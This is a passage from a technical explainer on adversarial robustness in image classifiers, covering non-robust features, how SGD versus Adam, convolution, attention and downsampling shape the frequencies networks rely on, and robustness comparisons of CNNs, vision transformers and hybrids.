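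In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical imaging tasks, with perturbations of up to 4/255. For tissue slides, the network trained on mislabelled images reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), compared with 11% for guessing. They also used adversarial training to discourage non-robust features. Across the five tasks, this lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 12 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from almost zero to between 57% and 74%. Clean accuracy fell most for the tissue slides, from 88.6% to 76.1%.

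Not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Nakkiran (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

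Frequency isn't part of the definition of a non-robust feature either, and the relabelling experiment did not measure it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the two are linked. The paper compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On 10.0% of the images only the standard network was right, and on 4.3% only the robust one was. The standard network's 5.7-point lead in clean accuracy is the difference between these figures.

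Zhang and colleagues then removed high frequencies from the images and retested the standard network. On images that only this network had classified correctly, a filter that kept frequencies within a radius of 30 reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. On images that both networks had classified correctly, a milder filter with a radius of 50 reduced it to 85.1%. This contrast exaggerates the role of fine detail, because the filters differ in strength and images on which the two networks disagree are probably harder.

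The milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Fine detail can therefore cause errors even without an attacker. Even a reliable feature is sometimes wrong, and the high-frequency feature in the worked example points to the wrong class for 2.3% of images.

The experiment also shows a limit of the linear model. When Zhang and colleagues moved the high frequencies of these misclassified images onto images that both networks had classified correctly, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. In a linear classifier, a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the image, but in a deep network the effect of fine detail seems to depend heavily on the rest of the image.

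### Frequencies the task does not need

Large weights can also fall on frequencies that do not help classification, which Ma and colleagues call irrelevant frequencies. Deleting the highest frequencies from the training images hardly lowered test accuracy, and neither did deleting the weakest waves of each image, whatever their frequency.

"Irrelevant" may be too strong a word, since Yin and colleagues showed that high frequencies contain label information and that filtering them out lowers accuracy somewhat. Some of the waves that Ma and colleagues removed were probably redundant, and others slightly useful.

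Their linear analysis assumes that the irrelevant frequencies are exactly zero throughout the training data, which is the extreme case, and that the model predicts a number instead of a class. As in the four-pixel example from the first section, many models then fit the data perfectly, and their loss under attack is proportional to the sum of their squared weights, so the most robust one has zero weight on every irrelevant frequency.

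The optimiser determines which of these models training reaches. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the error in the weight for frequency i by 1 − ησᵢ², where η is the learning rate and σᵢ² is the variance of that frequency in the data. If the variance is zero, the frequency is irrelevant and its weight stays at its random starting value. Ma and colleagues note that starting the weights at zero would solve this problem in this model.

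Adam and RMSProp rescale the step for each weight, so weights with small gradients still move quickly. Ma and colleagues studied a simplified version, sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. This can put weight on a frequency that never occurs in the data. Suppose the images are rows of three pixels and never contain the fastest wave, which has the pattern (1, −2, 1). A gradient of (3, 1, −1) contains none of that wave, because 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. But the signs of the gradient are (1, 1, −1), and 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so a step in this direction changes the weight on the wave.

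Once the errors in the useful weights are small, nothing pushes the unwanted weight back to zero. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the correct weights on three frequencies were 5, 10 and 0, and the data never contained the third frequency. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent both brought the clean loss close to zero, but the loss under attack was 1.146 times as high with sign gradient descent as with gradient descent. That ratio implies that sign gradient descent left a weight of about 4.3 on the third frequency.

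### SGD and Adam in deep networks

Ma and colleagues compared the optimisers on seven image datasets, averaging over three training runs. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for the five datasets they tested under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Caltech101 consists of photographs of objects in 101 categories, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean, SGD | Clean, Adam | Robust, SGD | Robust, Adam |
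|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 96.5% | 49.8% | 47.5% |
| Caltech101 | 70.8% | 72.3% | 27.9% | 22.0% |
| Imagenette | 89.4% | 89.8% | 14.3% | 6.2% |

The gap between SGD and Adam was often wider for random noise. On Imagenette with Gaussian noise of variance 0.05, the SGD network kept 67.2% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for the Adam network. But with either optimiser, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 1% at 4/255, half the standard budget, so SGD does not make a network robust by the usual standards.

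These networks used neither batch normalisation nor weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With batch normalisation added, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 was still higher with SGD (48.6%) than with Adam (37.7%). Weight decay might narrow the gap, since it shrinks weights that the task does not need. The optimiser mattered little when Ma and colleagues trained only the final layers of a pretrained vision transformer on Imagenette. At 1/255, robust accuracy was 1.3% with SGD and 0.7% with Adam.

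To connect the comparison with weight size, Ma and colleagues estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. They multiplied the constants of the layers, which gives only a loose upper bound. The bound was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, as the linear theory predicts, but it is a poor guide to how much robustness differs. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a difference of 4%, while accuracy averaged over several kinds of perturbation was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam.

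Other work finds a similar advantage for SGD, but not in every setting. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) compared the two optimisers on handwritten digits and three medical imaging tasks. SGD always had lower error on noisy test data, and the gap usually widened as the noise increased. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate networks on clean and attacked images and combines them. It achieved the best balance with Adam for the clean images and SGD for the attacked ones. Using Adam for the attacked images clearly reduced robustness.

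*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compared gradient descent with sign descent under ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks, but sign descent did better in a simpler class of networks without bias terms. The advantage of SGD is therefore not universal, and it may depend on the combination of architecture and attack norm.

### Which weights cost accuracy to remove

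In the worked example, reducing the weight on the faint feature from 14.4 to 0.55, the most robust value, raises robust accuracy from 31.7% to 91.6% but lowers clean accuracy from 99.5% to about 96%. Any change from the original ratio of weights lowers clean accuracy, because only one ratio maximizes it.

Suppose the faint feature is instead always zero in the data, but training has left a weight of 5 on it. Clean accuracy is 95.2%, the same as for the low-frequency feature alone, but robust accuracy is 48.7%. Setting the weight to zero raises robust accuracy to 90.9% and changes no prediction on clean images. This kind of fragility arises when training does not produce the most robust of several equally accurate models, so it implies no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

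Goh showed that the definition of a non-robust feature covers both fragile features that are informative in themselves and mixtures of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Such a mixture is useful but not robust, even though its fragile part contributes nothing to accuracy. The fixed-target experiment can distinguish the two cases. If networks learned only mixtures, the perturbations would alter just the useless part. A new network trained on the perturbed images would then learn to connect their visible content with the wrong labels, and it would fail on ordinary images. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at least some of the fragile features were informative in themselves.

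The robustness gap between SGD and Adam is harder to attribute to one cause. Adam's clean accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than SGD's on all five datasets in the table. Gradient descent learns faint features slowly even when they are useful, because the factor 1 − ησᵢ² is close to 1 when the variance σᵢ² is small. Some of SGD's extra robustness may therefore come from using informative faint patterns less, which slightly lowers accuracy, and the rest from smaller weights on frequencies that the task does not need.

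Informative faint features do not always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one is also perfectly robust, yet standard training produces a fragile one. In the worked example, the trade-off is unavoidable because the two classes overlap in the low-frequency feature, and the faint feature provides information that no other feature does. If a more robust feature could separate the same cases, a classifier could do without the faint one and lose no accuracy.

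## How convolution, attention and downsampling shape the frequencies a network uses

A linear classifier gives each frequency a single weight, but in a deep network, the effect of a faint pattern on the output depends on every layer it passes through. Convolution, attention and downsampling (which shrinks the grid of values inside the network) combine or select values by position, so they can strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

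The row 1, −1, 1, −1 is the highest-frequency wave that four pixels can represent. The table shows what some simple operations do to it if the row wraps around, so that the last pixel is next to the first.

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Attention with equal weights on all four pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Convolution with the kernel (−1, 2, −1) | 4, −4, 4, −4 |
| Convolution with the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
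| Downsampling by keeping every second pixel | 1, 1 |

Equal-weight attention removes the wave, but convolution can either amplify it or remove it, depending on the kernel. Downsampling turns it into a constant.

### Convolution treats each frequency separately

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, its kernel, at every position, so a wave comes out with the same frequency, although its strength and position may change. By the convolution theorem,

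wave k in the output = (wave k in the kernel) × (wave k in the input),

where each term is a Fourier coefficient. Write ω for the angle by which a wave advances from one pixel to the next, which is 0 for a constant and π for the alternating row. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) multiplies a wave by 2 − 2cos ω, which is 0 for a constant and 4 for the fastest wave. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 multiplies it by (1 + cos ω)/2, which is 1 for a constant and 0 for the fastest wave.

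In a stack of convolutions with nothing in between, these factors multiply. Three layers of the filter (−1, 2, −1) amplify the fastest wave 64 times and a wave of half that frequency 8 times. Small differences in how much each layer amplifies different frequencies can therefore become large in a deep network.

By the uncertainty principle, a kernel that is narrow in space must be broad in frequency, which limits how selectively it can filter frequencies. A one-pixel kernel multiplies every frequency by the same amount. The frequency response of a kernel with k neighbouring weights is a polynomial of degree k − 1 in e^(−iω), so it can be zero at no more than k − 1 frequencies. On a row of 32 pixels, a three-pixel kernel can therefore remove at most 2 of the 32 Fourier components, while a 32-pixel kernel can keep any one and remove the other 31.

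A narrow kernel therefore can't respond only to a few low frequencies, but it can still favour low frequencies over high ones. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 does this, while (−1, 2, −1), which has the same width, favours high frequencies. Training determines whether the network uses high-pass filters.

### Local and full-width convolutions

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of training in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They started from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, whose layers together amount to one set of weights β. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives every pixel, gradient descent favours a β with a small sum of squares, whatever the depth. In an L-layer network with full-width convolutions, whose kernels are as wide as the image, it favours a β whose Fourier transform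 has a small ℓ2/L norm, so β tends to use few frequencies.

The convolution theorem may explain this. A network with L layers can give a wave a total weight of b if each layer contributes a factor of b^(1/L), which makes the sum of squared weights L · b^(2/L). With three layers, this sum is 12 for one wave of weight 8 and 24 for eight waves of weight 1, so it is smaller when the weight is concentrated on one frequency.

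The theorem doesn't determine which frequencies the network will use. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that narrow kernels bias it towards higher frequencies, because their energy can't stay within the low frequencies. They trained small networks of several kinds on CIFAR-10, attacked them with PGD and computed the average spectrum of the perturbations. Networks with local convolutions had more high-frequency energy in both their weights and their perturbations than networks with full-width convolutions, and the difference grew with depth.

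The researchers also trained locally connected networks, which have equally narrow kernels but learn separate weights for each position. These had much less energy in the high frequencies than the convolutional networks, especially when they were deep. The uncertainty principle applies to their kernels too, so it can't be the whole explanation, and sharing weights across positions also matters.

In a follow-up, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) varied the kernel width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The share of the weights' energy at high frequencies fell as the kernels got wider. They also compared local and full-width kernels on five datasets. Local kernels gave higher-frequency weights on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but the results differed for images of handwritten digits and clothing,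 which contain little useful fine detail. The architecture influences which of the features present in the data a network learns.

In the most direct test, the researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image, with a different pattern for each class. They confined the patterns to a low, middle or high band of frequencies. The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. Every network used the low-frequency pattern almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of the deeper linear networks on the other two bands.

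| Type of layer | No hidden pattern | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

A fully connected linear network can compute anything that a linear convolutional one can, so it could have used the hidden pattern too, but it didn't learn to. This supports the claim that local convolutions make faint high-frequency evidence easier to learn, although real images don't contain evidence as reliable as this artificial pattern.

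The spectrum of a network's weights was less closely correlated with the spectrum of the attacks on it than in the linear classifier of the previous section. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35 for linear networks and between 0.28 and 0.50 for nonlinear ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the network's features to change the label.

Removing the bias towards high frequencies did not make the networks robust. PGD succeeded on between 99.7% and 100% of images for every architecture, including fully connected networks and vision transformers. Success rates this high could hide differences that would appear at a smaller perturbation budget, but they rule out local convolution as the general cause of vulnerability. Local convolution affects which frequencies an attack uses, but an attacker can use others.

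### Attention as an average

Self-attention gives each pair of patches a score p, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of patch j for patch i = exp(pᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pᵢₖ).

An exponential is always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights for each patch add up to 1, so the new value for a patch is a weighted average of all the patches' values. If the scores are equal, it is the plain average, which is 0 for the alternating row. By contrast, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) has negative weights, so it can amplify differences between neighbours.

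Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that repeated averaging of this kind is a low-pass filter. If A is the matrix of softmax weights and z the row of patch values, then

‖non-constant part of Aᵗz‖ / ‖constant part of Aᵗz‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

This happens because an average with positive weights always lies between the smallest and largest values. Each application of A leaves a constant row unchanged and shrinks the range of any other row. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes the scores, and the paper extends the result to layers with different matrices.

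"High frequency" in this theorem means everything except the constant part, so it includes broad shapes as well as fine detail. Taken literally, the theorem implies that all patches of an image become alike, which is a known problem in very deep vision transformers.

The theorem also describes the limit of many layers. A single attention layer can raise the frequency of a pattern. Suppose four patches have the values 1, 1, −1, −1. If the first and third patches attend almost entirely to the first one, and the second and fourth to the third one, the output is close to 1, −1, 1, −1. The paper's bound for one layer allows for this. For n patches whose scores lie between −α and α, the non-constant part grows at most by a factor of

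√( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) × ‖W‖,

where W is the matrix that the layer applies to the values and ‖W‖ is the most it can stretch them. The square root is 1 when all the scores are zero and approaches √n when they are large. With 196 patches, the usual number for a 224 × 224 image, it can be as large as 14. Without a limit on the scores, the bound guarantees smoothing in every layer only if ‖W‖ is below 1/14.

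### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

Besides attention, transformers use a skip connection, which adds the attention layer's input back to its output, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each patch separately. In the bound of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the skip connection adds 1 to the growth factor, so the non-constant part no longer has to shrink. The feed-forward network multiplies the factor by its Lipschitz constant, which may be above 1.

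The fast pattern can still become weaker relative to the rest. For example, if a row is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, equal-weight attention returns 0.5 everywhere, and adding the input gives 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9. The alternating part is still ±0.1, but the average has doubled. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that skip connections, feed-forward networks and multiple attention heads only slow the smoothing, because they amplify all frequencies equally.

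That describes their bounds, but not every set of weights. If the matrix W reverses the sign of the values, the same layer subtracts the average instead of adding it. The output is then 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, so attention and the skip connection together act as a high-pass filter. Two attention heads with opposite signs can do the same. We therefore have to measure real transformers to find out whether they smooth their inputs.

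The paper's remedies for smoothing improved clean accuracy by up to 1.1% for DeiT, 0.6% for CaiT and 0.5% for Swin, three families of vision transformer. This is one sign that these models smooth too much. In one of the remedies, each attention head learns how strongly to amplify the part of its weights that differs from a plain average.

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured the smoothing directly by taking the Fourier transform of the feature maps (the grids of values passed between layers) and comparing the strength of the highest frequency with that of the constant component. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always lowered the relative strength of the highest frequency, except for early ones, which raised it. Feed-forward layers also raised it. Over the whole network, the vision transformer tended to reduce high frequencies,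 while a ResNet amplified them.

Park and Kim also added random noise in one frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy when the noise was at high frequencies, and the transformer lost more when it was at low frequencies. This matches the measurements of the feature maps, but random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. Because early and late layers behave differently, they suggest using convolutions early in a network and attention later.

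### Fine detail inside a patch

Despite these results, a vision transformer may still be able to use fine detail, because attention averages only across patches, after the patch embedding has encoded the pixels inside each one. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels has 768 values, and in a common size of vision transformer the embedding turns them into 768 numbers, so it can keep all the information in the patch.

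A fine pattern can survive attention when each patch contains more than one pixel. Suppose the row 1, −1, 1, −1 is divided into two patches of two pixels. An embedding with the weights (1, −1)/2 turns each patch into the number 1, and because the two values are equal, attention leaves them unchanged whatever its weights are. Equal-weight attention removed the same wave completely when each pixel was its own patch.

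The frequencies in a transformer's feature maps therefore differ from those in the image. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the image, while the pixels can represent up to 112. Attention can smooth out differences between patches and still pass on a fine texture that the embedding has encoded as a number.

The embedding is a convolution whose kernel and step are both as wide as the patch. Ortega Caro and colleagues used this to test whether sharing weights also matters in transformers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and stopped training a ResNet-18 at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Attacks on the transformers had more low-frequency energy than attacks on the ResNet, and smaller patches led to higher-frequency attacks. Giving the embedding separate weights for each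 patch position shifted the attacks to still lower frequencies. It also lowered clean accuracy by up to 4.5 points, although accuracy stayed the same with 4-pixel patches.

On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues found the same order among pretrained models. Attacks on convolutional networks had the highest frequencies and attacks on vision transformers the lowest, with hybrids in between. Larger patches were again associated with lower-frequency attacks.

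Larger patches also help against random noise if the embedding is a low-pass filter. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that the noise energy passing through such an embedding is at most a constant divided by the square of the patch width. Increasing the width from 16 to 32 pixels can cut this energy to a quarter, because random errors partly cancel when averaged. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by raising every pixel in the patch by ε, which raises the patch's average by ε regardless of patch size.

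### Downsampling and aliasing

Most CNNs shrink their feature maps several times. Many compute the convolution only at every second position (a stride of two). Others use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small square.

When a grid is downsampled, frequencies too high for the smaller grid turn into false low ones, which is called aliasing. For example, when a row of 32 pixels shrinks to 16, the fastest wave it can hold has 8 cycles. A wave of 12 cycles then takes the same values as a wave of 4 cycles, and a wave of 15 cycles the same values as a wave of 1, so later layers can't distinguish them.

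According to *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), shrinking a feature map by a factor of d in each direction makes its new spectrum the average of d² shifted copies of the old one. With a stride of two, each frequency on the smaller grid combines four frequencies from the larger one, and usually only one of the four is low enough for the smaller grid to represent.

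Aliasing lets an attacker turn a faint, high-frequency pattern into a broad change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built a toy system that measures horizontal changes in brightness and keeps only the pixels in even rows and columns. A high-frequency pattern with a budget of 16/255 was almost invisible in the input but drastically changed the output. The attacker needed to control only the pixels the system kept, and could use the discarded ones to make the pattern less noticeable.

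ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also moves energy between frequencies. For example, it turns the wave 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which has an average of 0.5. A later averaging layer would have removed the original wave, but it preserves this new average. The convolution theorem therefore describes single layers and linear networks exactly, but not a whole CNN.

The standard remedy for aliasing is to shrink the feature map only after removing the frequencies that the smaller grid can't represent. Blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 removes the alternating row, but it leaves 15% of a 12-cycle wave on a row of 32 pixels and weakens a 4-cycle wave that should pass unchanged. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) removes the unwanted frequencies exactly. It takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the frequencies that fit on the smaller grid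 and transforms back.

### Does removing aliasing make a network robust?

Grabinski and colleagues had already compared each downsampled feature map with an alias-free version of it and found less aliasing in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. But this correlation doesn't show that aliasing causes adversarial vulnerability. If adversarial training makes a network respond less to high frequencies, there is less high-frequency energy to turn into false low frequencies, and aliasing falls as a side effect.

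Changing the architecture is a better test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba added blurring around the downsampling, pooling and ReLU steps, and modified ReLU so that at least 60% of the values in each feature map pass through. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget.

| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
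| Standard | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blurred input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Anti-aliasing improved robust accuracy a lot at small perturbation budgets but little at the standard one. It also lowered clean accuracy by 6 points, and by 18 points on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not use AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than reported.

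Besides removing aliasing, their changes discarded detail through repeated blurring and altered the ReLU function. When Grabinski, Jung and colleagues changed only the downsampling, the effect was much smaller. With standard training on CIFAR-10, exact alias-free pooling lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.7% and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 7.2% to 10.0%. They concluded that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust.

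ImageNet results support the same conclusion. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) added a smoother cutoff to the method, because a sharp one leaves ripples around edges. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and bad weather rose from 40.8% to 50.8%. Accuracy under a one-step attack at 1/255 rose from 36.0% to 57.7%, but under a strong version of PGD at the same perturbation limit, it rose only from 0.07% to 0.67%. Part of the gain on corrupted images may come from differences in training, since the comparison network was ready-made.

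Alias-free pooling has a larger effect on a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. This training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. In experiments by Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 90.4% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Alias-free pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 36.7%. Ordinary blurring before downsampling raised it to only 0.1%, even though it removed nearly all of the aliasing.

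The benefit of alias-free downsampling seems to come mostly from avoiding the collapse. In the later study, one of the networks that Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper trained with FGSM didn't collapse even with ordinary downsampling. Its accuracy under PGD was 32.5%, and alias-free pooling raised it only to about 33.2%. Aliasing can't be the sole cause of the collapse. A wide ResNet with the original alias-free method averaged 29.7% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so at least one run probably lost much of its robustness even though the downsampling had no aliasing.

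*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) also found that the features behind the collapse don't always come from very high frequencies or aliasing, although it still describes anti-aliasing as promising.

A network can remove aliasing without deleting fine detail. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) resamples feature maps unevenly before shrinking them, which lowers high frequencies enough for the smaller grid to represent them. With FGSM training on CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

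## What happens when convolution is added to vision transformers

Shao and colleagues found that, among public ImageNet models, transformers with convolutions in front were more accurate and less robust. The reason may be that convolution can amplify the fine detail that attention tends to smooth out. But the models differed in much more than convolution, and later comparisons with better-matched training have weakened this explanation.

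### A ResNet in front of a transformer

Shao and colleagues used public checkpoints (files of trained weights) for the ImageNet models instead of training their own. They argued that the designers had tuned each model well, while training all the models with a single recipe might favour some designs. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01.

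ViT-B/16 is a plain transformer with 12 blocks and patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The hybrid ViT-B/16-Res applies 12 blocks of the same kind to the feature maps of a ResNet-50 instead of to raw patches. T2T-ViT, another hybrid, first merges neighbouring patches in several rounds, which helps it learn edges and lines. Swin restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers. ConvNeXt is a CNN with large kernels and a patch-like first layer, both modelled on transformers.

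| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 47.7% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
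| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

With the ResNet front, clean accuracy was 8.3 points higher, but accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001 was 12.1 points lower, a drop too large to be sampling error. Under PGD at the same budget, the drop was only 3.4 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 1,000 images. Swin-S also looked about as robust as the other hybrids under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.9%.

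T2T-ViT-24 has ten more transformer blocks than T2T-ViT-14 and did better on every measure. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger share of attention makes a hybrid more robust, but T2T-ViT-24 also has wider layers and almost three times as many parameters. Among the plain transformers, however, the smaller ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16.

The plain transformers' advantage does not seem to come from stopping PGD too early. When Shao and colleagues increased the number of steps, the loss of ViT-S/16 levelled off well below that of a ResNet-18. But the advantage exists only at tiny perturbation budgets. No model kept more than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), which is smaller than the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

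### Splitting the attack by frequency

Shao and colleagues tested which frequencies reduced accuracy by using a filtered attack that kept either the 32 × 32 lowest frequencies of the PGD perturbation or the 192 × 192 highest. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.01.

| Model | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
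| ViT-B/16-Res | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 77.7% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The low-frequency part took 20 points off the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 but only 5 off that of the hybrid. The high-frequency part took 42 points off ViT-B/16 and 77 off the hybrid. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added modules raise accuracy by memorising high-frequency patterns that recur in the training images, and that an attacker can easily disturb these patterns.

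The low-frequency filter, though, keeps only about 2% of the 224 × 224 cosine waves, while the high-frequency filter keeps about 73%. If a perturbation had the same energy in every wave, its high-frequency part would have six times the ℓ2 norm of its low-frequency part and would do more damage even to a network equally sensitive to all frequencies. The "high" band also begins at only 16 cycles across the image, or one cycle every 14 pixels, so it includes many middle frequencies.

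The remaining quarter of the waves pass neither filter. They change slowly in one direction and quickly in the other, like fine vertical or horizontal stripes. Leaving them out may be one reason neither part damaged ViT-B/16 nearly as much as the whole perturbation.

Comparing two networks under the same filter avoids the problem of unequal size, but PGD optimised the perturbation as a whole. An ℓ∞ attack usually pushes most pixel values to the edge of the budget, so its total energy is similar for every network. If PGD puts more of that energy into high frequencies when it attacks the hybrid, it puts less into low ones. That shift alone could explain both the hybrid's higher accuracy on the low-frequency part and its lower accuracy on the high-frequency part, and the hybrid might still be vulnerable to an attack designed for low frequencies.

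The results at a budget of 0.1 suggest that this is a real problem. With ten times the budget, the hybrid's accuracy on the low-frequency part fell only from 79.0% to 75.1%, and ResNet50-32x4d's rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. A larger budget could not weaken an optimal attack on low frequencies, because the attacker could always reuse the smaller perturbation. Measuring vulnerability within a frequency band requires an attack limited to that band.

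*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) later found a similar difference using filtered attacks. It attributes the damage mainly to middle and high frequencies in CNNs, and to low and middle frequencies in transformers.

Shao and colleagues also compared images of the features in each network's first block. The CNNs' features showed clear edges and lines, while ViT-B/16's showed hardly any. But to get feature maps of equal size, they enlarged the transformers' input images to 1792 × 1792 pixels, eight times the usual width. Each 16 × 16 patch then covered only 2 × 2 pixels of the original image, too few to show much of an edge or a line. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the transformer detects at its normal resolution.

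### Certified accuracy

An attack gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower one. Shao and colleagues computed certificates by denoised randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives the most common label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no ℓ2 change smaller than

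R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.25 in this experiment, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.001 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.39, so a certified radius of 0.4 covers the smallest AutoAttack budget. At that radius, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16, 39.2% for ConvNeXt-S, 33.5% for T2T-ViT-14 and 31.4% for a ResNet-50. The plain transformer again did best, but its lead over ConvNeXt-S was 5 points, compared with 32 under AutoAttack.

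T2T-ViT-14 has a certified accuracy of 33.5%, even though AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 12.9%, because the certificate applies to the network combined with the noise and the denoiser, not just the network. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on how well the network classifies denoised images. With the same noise and no attack, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 47.8% correctly, so the gap between them existed before any adversarial change. The certified comparison leaves out ViT-B/16-Res, so it can't confirm the effect of the ResNet front.

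### The same transformer with different training

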